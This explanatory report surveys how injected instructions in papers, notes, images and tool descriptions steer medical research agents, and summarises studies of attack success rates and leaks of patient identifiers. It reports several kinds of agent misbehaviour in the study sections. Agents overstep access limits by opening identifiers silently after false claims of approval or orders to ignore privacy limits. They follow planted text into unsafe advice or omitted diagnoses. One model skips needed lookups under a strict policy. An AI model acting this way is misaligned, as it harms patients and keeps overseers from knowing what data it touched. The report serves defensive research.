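# Injected instructions and patient data leaks in AI research agents

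## Research agents, patient data and injected instructions

A research agent is a language model that carries out a research task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and code. Research groups and medical centres have begun to connect these agents to patient data because agents can do much of the work in medical research, such as finding the right patients in a database, running the statistics and comparing the result with the literature. The agents also read a lot of text that strangers wrote, and some of it could contain an injected instruction, a passage that the agent comes across while reading and treats as a command. An agent that follows one might give patient records to someone with no right to see them, or work out which person a record without a name belongs to.

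### How a research agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools, unlike older software, which follows a fixed script. The agent receives a task, reads some material and calls a tool, such as a database query. The software around the model runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result, chooses the next call, and continues until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. The software developer Simon Willison describes this as tools in a loop, and points out that the earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory. A web page that the agent opened at the third step can therefore still influence the thirtieth, unless the software has trimmed the conversation in between.

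Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model runs under), the tools, and the environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can reach. A model can open a hospital database or contact a website only if someone has supplied a tool for it.

*Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) illustrates the loop with a genetic analysis. A researcher supplies the exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) of a patient and both parents, and asks for variants that might explain a disease. The agent picks the programs for cleaning, aligning and comparing the sequences. Partway through, the alignment program rejects an index file because of its format. The agent diagnoses the fault, rebuilds the index and resumes. It then checks the variants against public databases and returns a ranked list for a person to review.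 Corpas and colleagues consider the system an agent because it makes this repair. Their test is to disturb an intermediate result and see whether the system changes what it does next.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology*, make much the same distinction. A conventional pipeline runs steps that researchers wrote beforehand, and an assistant mostly waits for the user to direct its next action, whereas a research agent revises its own plan in response to what it finds. This ability to revise its plan also creates the security problem. A fixed pipeline that meets an odd sentence in a file will process it as text or crash, but an agent is designed to let what it reads change its next action, including sentences in other people's papers.

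Some working research agents already have access to patient databases. The agent in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) can query several clinical databases, including MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. It can also read and write files and draft Word reports. Its standing instructions describe it as an independent researcher who explores the data before analysing it. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a 2026 paper on clinical agents, mentions that multiple medical centres have piloted OpenAI and Anthropic products that bring patients' data into an agent. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss "AI scientists" that would run whole research projects with minimal human supervision and use health records as one source of hypotheses.

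### The data an agent may hold

Much of this data comes as structured records, in tables of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and dates drawn from hospital systems or insurance claims. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates studies of such records, shows that a valid estimate of a treatment's effect depends on when each patient's follow-up starts and ends, and on whether a row stands for a patient or for a single event. The tables therefore have to be detailed, and a hospital that removes all timing information to protect its patients may make the study impossible.

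Clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write, often contain information missing from the tables. *CohortFlow* (2026), which concerns agents that assemble groups of patients for study, describes an earlier method that uses the tables first and turns to the notes only for patients whom the tables leave unresolved, since analysing notes is expensive. It also describes a system for selecting patients from cancer genomic data, which are often lists of variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Agents work with images too. Li and colleagues mention SP-Mind, an agent whose developers tested it on tasks that included images of pancreatic tumour tissue. Agents also work with summary statistics, such as the survival rate in a group of patients or the strength of the association between each of many variants and a disease.

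The harm a leak can do depends partly on how closely the data are tied to individuals. Identified data contain direct identifiers, such as a name or hospital record number, which identify a person on their own. The US privacy law HIPAA protects identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. This information is called protected health information (PHI). De-identified data still have a row for every patient, but someone has removed or altered details so that the rows are no longer readily tied to people. The rows usually still contain quasi-identifiers, such as age, postcode or admission date, which identify a person only in combination. Laws differ on how much must be removed before a table counts as de-identified.

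Aggregate data have no row for each patient. "Median survival was 14 months among 212 patients over 70" is an aggregate result, and researchers often publish such figures. They are safer than rows but can still reveal a patient's data. If an average covers only two patients, either can calculate the other's value from their own.

These labels also fit some kinds of data better than others. Deleting the name column from a table is easy, but a clinical note may mention the patient's employer mid-sentence, and a long enough list of genetic variants is distinctive even without a name.

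### Injected instructions

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes as numbers. That sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the researcher's question, the rows from the database and the text of a web page. Developers put markers between them, but the markers are tokens too. Any tendency to give the researcher more weight than a web page comes from the model's training, which doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so. Willison (2025) concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

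In 2022, Willison named the problem "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Even if prevention can't be guaranteed, researchers still have to measure how often a given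 model actually follows planted instructions.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how someone other than the user can attack an application built on a language model. Most people had previously pictured the attacker as a user typing something into a chatbot to get round its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which fetches web pages or emails will feed a stranger's text to the model on the user's behalf, and they named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. "Injected instruction" here means the text that such an attack relies on. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. Some of the text that influenced Bing Chat was invisible to a person looking at the page. The threats they listed included data theft, for example through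 an assistant that can read email, open personal data and send messages. The idea still matters, but the demonstrations were qualitative and the models are long out of date, so the paper provides little evidence about the risk from any current system.

The two kinds of attacker are easy to confuse because people also use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its safeguards. Willison complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking dismiss the whole subject as embarrassing chatbot replies. In the indirect case, a researcher asks an ordinary question, and a third party's text changes what the agent does with the researcher's access. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this agent hijacking.

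In a hospital, a third party's text can come from sources other than the web. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, note that someone could embed instructions in clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere, or in other outside documents. They present this as a possibility and report no case of it. An imported note could therefore contain both patient data that needs protection and injected instructions.

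### The three conditions for a leak

Exfiltration is the movement of data to a person or place not authorised to have it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a list of what an agent needs before an injected instruction can bring that about:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have controlled;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data.

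Any tool that can send an email or make a web request meets the last condition, even if the request only loads an image. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers reported this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, and adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. None of them is a medical research agent, so the list is better evidence that the attack works than of how often patient data leak. The companies fixed almost all of the problems promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This removed the third condition but left the models about as easy to mislead as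 before. No vendor can block that route for a research group that connects its own database, document reader and search tool to a model, which is a common way to build a research agent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that alters or deletes records without sending them anywhere, which is serious in a hospital even though no data leaks.

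An invented example shows how the conditions apply to ordinary research. A hospital's cancer group has a table with one row for each of 1,200 de-identified patients. The table omits names and record numbers but includes age, sex, diagnosis, treatment, year of treatment and survival, which the study needs. The group gives an agent this table, a folder of published papers and a web search tool that can also open the pages it finds, and asks it to compare the cohort's outcomes with published ones. The agent calculates survival from the table, reads the papers for comparable figures and searches for newer studies. It notices that one of the newer studies counts survival from diagnosis instead of from treatment, so it recalculates from the table.

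This agent meets all three conditions. The table is private data because, although it contains no names, the hospital has approved only this group to use it. The web pages are untrusted content, and so are the papers, since the group chose them but didn't write them. The search tool can carry data out, because every search sends words to an outside company and opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. Nobody in the group has been reckless. Comparing the patients with the literature requires access to both, and a search tool is the obvious way to get the literature.

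If the group removed the search tool, the folder of papers could still mislead the agent, perhaps into a wrong comparison, but the agent would have no direct way to send rows of patient data to a stranger. The data could still leak through the finished report, which people will pass on.

An attacker can steal data from an agent that meets all three conditions of the trifecta, but only if the model follows the planted text. An agent can also leak data by accident, which requires only access to private data and a way to send it out. For example, an agent looking for similar cases might put one patient's unusual combination of age, diagnosis and treatment into a search query.

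### Disclosure and re-identification

The 1,200 patients face two risks. The first is disclosure, in which rows from the table reach someone who isn't authorised to have them. The second is re-identification, in which someone, or the agent itself, links a row to a particular person. Re-identification usually requires auxiliary data, meaning outside information such as a news story, an obituary or a public register.

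When records include names, anyone who receives them also learns who the patients are. With de-identified records, the two harms, disclosure and identification, can occur separately. A stranger could receive the entire table and never learn who anyone in it is. That is still a disclosure, and the stranger can keep the table and may be able to identify patients later if better auxiliary data turn up. In a less familiar case, the agent identifies a patient even though the table never leaves the hospital. Suppose that the agent, while searching for published outcomes, opens a local newspaper's article about a man with a very rare tumour, matches his age and treatment to one row, and writes his name in its working notes. Anyone who reads those notes now knows how his treatment went, and perhaps things about his illness that he never told the newspaper.

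A person trying to re-identify patients ordinarily has to obtain the table and then search for auxiliary data. The agent in the example already has the table and a tool for finding that data.

The two harms also call for different protections. A rule that limits where the agent can send data may stop the table from leaving, but it doesn't prevent a match made from an article already in the folder. Removing quasi-identifiers makes that match harder, but the agent could still send the table out. Li and colleagues suggest setting a rule in advance that a person must approve any release of sensitive data by an agent. That rule would not apply in the newspaper case, because the agent released nothing.

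## How text in research material can steer an agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that to inject an instruction, an attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it. Biomedical research has many such places.

### Where untrusted text comes in

| What the agent reads | Who could write to it |
| --- | --- |
| Papers and preprints | The authors, and almost anyone can submit a preprint |
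| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post comments, and anyone who breaks into the site |
| Free-text clinical notes | Staff at the hospital or at another hospital whose notes it imports, and patients if the record includes their messages |
| Scanned documents, such as referral letters | Whoever wrote the original or handled it before scanning |
| Medical images | Hospital staff, outside imaging centres, and anyone who handles the files on the way |
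| Dataset descriptions | The researchers who deposited the dataset, and often the repository's staff |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | The tool's developer, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who could write to something that the other agent read |

Clinical notes could carry injected instructions even though hospital staff write them. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that progress notes often contain text copied from earlier notes and from other systems. The clinician who signed a note may therefore not have written all of it, and a planted sentence could spread through a patient's record as staff copy it forward.

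Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) write in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that external radiologists produce some of a hospital's scans and deliver them on a disc, often without protection, or through a server. A model that can interpret a scan can also read words in it, including words too faint or small for a doctor to notice.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because researchers rarely see them. Before an agent can use a tool, the surrounding software gives the model a short text, often written by outside developers, explaining what the tool does and how to call it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats tool descriptions as a separate route from documents and database records. It also lists messages between agents, since one misled agent can pass instructions to the next.

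Agents give some of these sources more weight than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) simulated more than 50 services, including email, a hospital system and a preprint archive, and attacked agents that used them. Against an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attacks succeeded 27% of the time when the injected text was in ordinary content such as emails and web pages. The rate rose to 63% when the text was in a tool's description, and to 83% when it was in a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat ordinary content as more external than their own tools. Research groups should therefore be careful about installing unfamiliar connectors, although it is usually much easier for an attacker to publish a paper than to get a tool installed in a hospital.

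### Why models follow planted text

Developers have tried to address the problem by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text. The operator's standing instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use text from a tool, such as a web page, as information without following any instructions in it. The hierarchy relies on markers that separate the parts of the conversation, so it can work only if the model keeps track of which marker applies to which text.

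In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the same passages of ordinary web text inside different markers, such as those for a user's message, a tool's output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were the same inside every marker, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

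Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's text. The model's internal activity depended almost entirely on how the text sounded rather than on how it was marked. The results were similar for other roles and models.

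This explains how a sentence on a web page can gain a user's authority. If it sounds like a user's request, the model may represent it internally as one, even though a marker labels it as tool output. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% in the group where it measured the most.

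That is only a correlation, but they also tested the cause experimentally. They planted text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning, then had another model reword it to remove the style but keep the argument. The planted text's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probe needs access to a model's internals, so the internal evidence comes from models with public weights. Closed models may work somewhat differently, though the behavioural tests did include some from OpenAI.

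Training still helps. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command in a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page, most models sent out the private file in 0% to 2% of trials, although gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, did so in 26%. When the hidden text imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of trials on every model.

Ye and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two ways a model can resist injected commands. It might ignore a command because it came from a web page, whatever its wording, or because it resembles attacks in the training data. The first kind of resistance would carry over to new attacks, but they argue that current training mostly produces the second. They cite earlier work in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. A low attack success rate on a benchmark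 is therefore good evidence of resistance to familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence of resistance to new ones.

Ranking sources also does little about planted text that contains no command. A research agent is supposed to use what it learns from notes and papers, so a rule against obeying them doesn't settle which of their statements it should accept. Sakib and colleagues tested notes that falsely reported that specialists agreed on a treatment. The models often had enough medical knowledge to reject these notes. Sakib and colleagues took records in which a model had followed the planted text and asked the same model to check that text separately against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of those records.

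### What the medical experiments measured

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) separates how text reaches an agent from the effect it has, such as a privacy leak, a misused tool or a changed recommendation. The distinction matters for the medical studies because their attacks reached agents in several ways, and most of the studies measured changes in recommendations.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rate, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, across 12 clinical scenarios. In half of the conversations, they added planted text to the patient's request for treatment. The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with planted text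 and in 4 of the 108 without it. The bad advice persisted at a later follow-up question in 75 of the 108 conversations with planted text.

They also tested larger models on a single scenario, in which the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario can show that the attack is possible but give only a rough idea of how often it works. More importantly for research agents, the injected text was inside the user's own message, as if malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the message before it reached the model. Nothing marked that text as coming from someone else, so the study doesn't show how readily the models would trust a document.

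Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared attacks that plant text in the user's question with attacks that plant it in a document the model retrieves. Their benchmark has 9,697 cases, most of them harmless or borderline questions, and includes 644 attacks of the first kind and 582 of the second. A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Across 13 open models without added defences, 75% to 100% of answers scored 2 or more when the text was in the question, compared with 53% to 92% when it was in a document. The gap was much wider for severe harm (a score of 3 or more), with rates of 64% to 99% for text in the question and 2% to 64% for text in a document.

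Lee, Jang and Choi think that planted documents distorted the framing or the citations more often than they led to dangerous advice. The models they tested are mostly from 2023 and 2024. They also counted as unsafe any judge response they could not parse, which may have raised the rates. Another judge model ranked the tested models differently on the document attacks. The comparison between the two paths is probably more informative than any single percentage.

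Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using scans, photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They put the injected text in the image, the prompt or the preceding image, and measured whether the model failed to report the cancer. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. After allowing for lesions that the models missed anyway, the attacks succeeded 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Faint text was somewhat less effective against the two Claude models, but about as effective against GPT-4o and Reka Core. The models were poor at the task even without an attack, so we probably can't infer much about newer models from the exact rates.

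Some developers hope that several agents discussing a case will catch what one would miss. Sakib and colleagues tested this with two systems. MDAgents assigns either one agent or a team to each case, while MedAgents has specialists discuss a case until they agree. The researchers edited the records in 591 medical exam questions, adding a passage that argued for a particular wrong answer. They then measured the share of previously correct decisions that changed to the attacker's choice.

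With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 29% of cases against a single model, 27% against MDAgents and 22% against MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (61%) than against the single model (52%). Discussion works by letting some agents correct others, but every agent reads the injected text in the patient record, so none has an unaltered copy. In teams of Llama agents, a majority agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five without an attack, and for almost two-thirds of records with one. Agents that share a folder of papers in a research system would be exposed in the same way.

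A person reading the result may not notice anything wrong, because an answer with something missing can still read well. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted text in hospital discharge letters to make a model omit a patient's illness from its answer. A second model that saw only the answers flagged 1 or 2 of 50, depending on the type of attack, and two physicians flagged almost none.

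Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a working agent. Their medical tests used a simulated hospital system in which agents could order tests, prescribe drugs and prepare bills. They compared indirect attacks, in which a third party plants the text, with direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. A program checked whether the harmful action had happened. Only one of the eight categories of harm concerned privacy. The table gives success rates for all eight together and for privacy alone.

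| Model and software | All harms, indirect | All harms, direct | Privacy, indirect | Privacy, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 38% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47% | 71% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 62% | 61% | 40% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 17% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 52% | 75% | 57% | 93% |
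| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 49% | 63% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 23% | 51% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 48% | 43% | 10% | 0% |

Direct attacks did better overall in six of the eight setups, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly a tie. For privacy alone, direct attacks did better in three setups, indirect attacks did better in three, and neither succeeded in the other two. The privacy percentages are consistent with about 30 tasks per setup, so 10% is probably only three cases.

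The rates also depend on how Chen and colleagues chose the attacks. They refined each one until it worked on a stand-in agent, usually one running GPT-5.1, and then replayed it against the other agents. An average piece of planted text would succeed less often. The attacks may also have worked better on OpenAI's other models than on Claude or Gemini. However, attackers who adapted to each target could have succeeded more often.

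### How far these results apply to leaks

All of these studies show that planted text can affect what a model does next, which is also the first step in a leak caused by an injected instruction. But the four question-and-answer studies (Lee, Jun and colleagues; Lee, Jang and Choi; Clusmann and colleagues; and Sakib and colleagues) ended with the model's answer or decision. Their models had no patient database to query and no way to send anything out. To leak data, an agent must find records, put them into a tool call and send them somewhere, and it could refuse at any of these steps.

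Changing a model's advice may also be easier than making it leak patient data. Medical advice is meant to depend on evidence in the documents, so a false guideline can mislead a model that is trying to answer correctly. Six of the eight attacks used by Sakib and colleagues relied on persuasion. A false claim about a drug gives an agent no reason to send records to a stranger, but a false claim about who has permission to receive them might.

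Models also seem to have learned to avoid privacy violations better than some other medical harms. When Chen and colleagues asked for harmful actions without any special attack, no request for a privacy violation succeeded in any setup, but the same agents prescribed a drug the patient was allergic to in 23% to 67% of cases. With refined attacks, agents were most likely to order expensive tests or drugs, where each choice looked medically defensible on its own.

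This is some reassurance about crude attempts to get patient data, but less about the leaks that matter most in research. A literature search containing a patient's age, diagnosis and treatment looks like ordinary work, much as an extra scan does, while a request to "send the patient's details to this address" looks like a privacy violation. Protection also varies a lot between models, and privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had success rates of 57% and 93%. Chen and colleagues count collecting or opening information that the task didn't require as a privacy risk, so a successful attack need not have sent any data outside the hospital.

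Their tests of research agents are closer to the cancer group's situation in the earlier example. These agents could search for papers in a simulated preprint archive, read them and run code. Across the same models, indirect attacks succeeded in 0% to 17% of cases against research agents and 19% to 66% against medical agents. Direct attacks on the research agents succeeded in 20% to 63% of cases. Reading papers may therefore be less risky than working inside a hospital system, but the two sets of tests had different harmful goals, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. A research agent with access to patient records would combine features of both kinds of agent. Other experiments have measured data leakage directly, though mostly outside medicine.

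### How current models perform

Newer models resist planted text better. Chen and colleagues' clearest comparison changed only the model running in OpenClaw. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 36% to 18% across all 14 domains, and from 48% to 19% in the medical domain. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a similar medical rate of 17%. Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, had the highest rate of any setup, at 56% across all domains.

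Developers also report safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result to date on an injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In the card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the new model as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. These results show progress, but a research group can't use them to estimate how often an agent would fail with the group's own documents and tools.

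According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests when an attack came directly through the chat, and a higher one when it came through tools and outside content. Chen and colleagues usually found the opposite in their medical tests. Both results can be right because the two sets of tests used different kinds of direct attack, and Chen and colleagues included refined attempts by a user to misuse the agent. Neither ordering is therefore a general rule.

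OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests come from users who ask for harmful things, such as help with fraud, and a model could get better at refusing them while still trusting a planted document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures in the model's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution is reasonable for injection tests, especially since few of them resemble a hospital setting.

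Published tests also differ in how persistent the attacker is. VentureBeat reported that when the firm Promptfoo independently tested GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, and that OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures. Jailbreaks come from the user, who can adjust each message after seeing the reply. Someone who plants a paper usually can't do that, but an agent may read many papers.

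### How a low rate adds up

Suppose that an agent follows an injected instruction with probability p each time it reads one, and that it reads n documents that contain one. The probability that it follows at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent reads n documents that each contain an injected instruction, and independently follows each instruction with probability p, its chance of ignoring all of them is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the agent would have about a 10% chance of following at least one instruction after 10 such documents, and about a 63% chance after 100.

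Most documents contain no injected instruction, so a realistic risk estimate also has to include how common such instructions are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one paper in 1,000 contains an injected instruction and that the agent follows 1% of those it reads. The chance of an incident is then 1 in 100,000 per paper. A project that reads 200 papers has about a 0.2% chance of at least one incident, which many groups would accept. A hospital whose agents read 100,000 papers a year has about a 63% chance each year. The medical studies don't measure how common injected instructions are, because Sakib and colleagues and Lee, Jang and Choi began with material that already contained the planted text.

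The formula assumes that p is the same for every document and that the outcomes are independent. In practice, the outcomes are likely to be related. If 100 web pages contain copies of the same sentence, a model may follow nearly all of them or nearly none. If it always follows either all or none, reading 100 copies is no riskier than reading one. For a given average p, this dependence makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula suggests, but failures also tend to occur together, perhaps in every hospital that uses the same model.

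Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to succeed, but the attempts were not independent of one another. Superalign, a vendor, reported figures from Anthropic's system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. Apparently, the agent resisted attack in some situations however often the testers tried, while in others the attacks succeeded within a few attempts.

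Extra safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. When the same model worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of terminal tools, the rate after 200 attempts was 0% with or without the safeguards.

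## What an agent can read and where it can send it

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the harm from planted text depends on an agent's environment as well as its model. An agent can leak only data it can open, and only if it has a way to send that data to an outside destination.

### The minimum necessary standard

In the United States, the main legal limit on opening identifiable records is HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. It requires hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by HIPAA to take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the PHI they need for a given purpose. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that an organisation decides in advance which groups of its staff need access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions. For example, a hospital might let billing staff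 see insurance details but not clinical notes.

The standard therefore sets access by role, and HHS does not require a hospital to review each use separately. If a researcher's role includes access to cancer records, an agent that uses the researcher's login will normally have the same access. A rule based only on roles applies equally to the researcher, who would open a few records at a time as the work required, and to the agent, which could open thousands in an afternoon.

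The standard doesn't apply when a clinician requests records to treat someone, or when patients have authorised the use, as participants in many studies do. Other studies use records without asking each patient, under a waiver from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research. In *Minimum Necessary*, its answers to common questions, HHS confirms that a hospital may reasonably rely on the waiver documents as evidence that the researcher is requesting no more than the study needs. The hospital may even release entire medical records without justifying each one, if its written policies explain why the purpose requires them. The decision about what is necessary can therefore come before the study starts, when nobody knows which records an agent will try to open.

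HHS issued its guidance in 2002 and last revised it in 2003. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health data, urged the department to update it. The standard also covers only PHI, so it places no limit on the cancer group's table of 1,200 patients if that table counts as de-identified.

A hospital can adopt a stricter rule that an agent may open patient identifiers only when it needs them for its current task. HIPAA doesn't require this, but it is sensible for software that chooses its own next step.

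### Access that the answer doesn't reveal

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials to test how well five models keep to that stricter rule. They used a simulator to create records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced each patient's direct identifiers with unique invented values. A program could later search for these markers to show where the identifiers had gone.

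The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned details such as the patient's name, address and social security number, and its description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required them. Four of the nine tasks, such as confirming a patient's contact details, required this information. The other five included staging kidney disease and checking for drug interactions.

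In each trial, the model first received the task and chose which tools to call. It then wrote its answer from what the tools returned and could make no more calls. Lee, Banerjee and Lee counted a trial as "silent access" if the model opened the identifiers without needing them and none of the markers appeared in the answer.

They gave the agent one of four levels of policy in its standing instructions:

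- an instruction to gather everything available, as a worst case;
- no privacy policy;
- an instruction to open identifiers only when strictly necessary;
- an institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, that listed the identifier tool as restricted.

They also framed the user's request in seven ways. One was plain. In the other six, the user posed as a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy limits, told it to fetch the full record first, or falsely claimed that someone had approved every tool call.

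The table gives the results for the five tasks that needed no identifiers. It combines all the framings and leaves out the worst-case policy.

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently | Share of accesses that were silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | about 90% |
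| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | none to count |

GPT-5.5's figures come from fewer than 20 accesses, all when it had no privacy policy. Under the worst-case policy, it opened identifiers in 20.9% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 still opened none. Lee, Banerjee and Lee ran these two models only once because of the cost, but reworded the framings four times for the other three. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the ranking may not be exact, but the gap between the top two models and the rest is large enough that it is probably real.

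The averages depend heavily on the mix of framings, since six of the seven pushed the agent towards opening more than it needed. With a plain request, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS opened identifiers 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. When the user falsely claimed approval, which was the most effective framing overall, the three models opened them 43% to 76% of the time. An agent that behaves well in everyday use may open far more when told it has permission.

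Written policies helped. Under the strictest one, the same three models opened identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, and they never did so silently in response to a plain request. But 48% to 93% of the remaining accesses were silent, depending on the model. Almost all of them followed a false claim of approval or an order to ignore privacy limits.

Someone who reads only the answers would miss these accesses, because a good answer about kidney disease wouldn't include a social security number even if the agent looked one up. The extra access didn't clearly improve the answers. A judge model scored them as similarly complete with and without it, though a second judge agreed only moderately with the first.

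A silent access still creates a risk, because the identifiers stay in the agent's conversation even though they never reached the user. An instruction that the agent reads ten steps later could lead it to send them somewhere, which it could not do if it had never opened them.

Strict policies can also block legitimate work. When instructed to open identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

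Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested only pressure from the user, not injected content, so their results don't show how often a false claim of approval in a web page or clinical note would have the same effect. The instruction hierarchy should lower the rate, but given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, a page that sounds like a user might be nearly as effective as a real user message.

Two other features of the design limit how far the results apply to a hospital. The program searched for exact markers and could have missed identifiers that the model paraphrased, so the true share of silent accesses may be somewhat lower. The tools also separated identifiers from clinical facts, but in real notes the two are often in the same sentence, so an agent can't read one without the other.

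### Checking each access before it runs

Lee, Banerjee and Lee then tried adding a check after the model decided to open identifiers but before the tool ran. They took 5,188 such decisions that DeepSeek had made under the strictest policy. The task needed identifiers in 3,832 of them and not in the other 1,356. They compared three kinds of check, none of which could see the identifiers.

| Check | Unneeded accesses allowed | Needed accesses blocked |
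| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek reviews its own decision | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 reviews DeepSeek's decision | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

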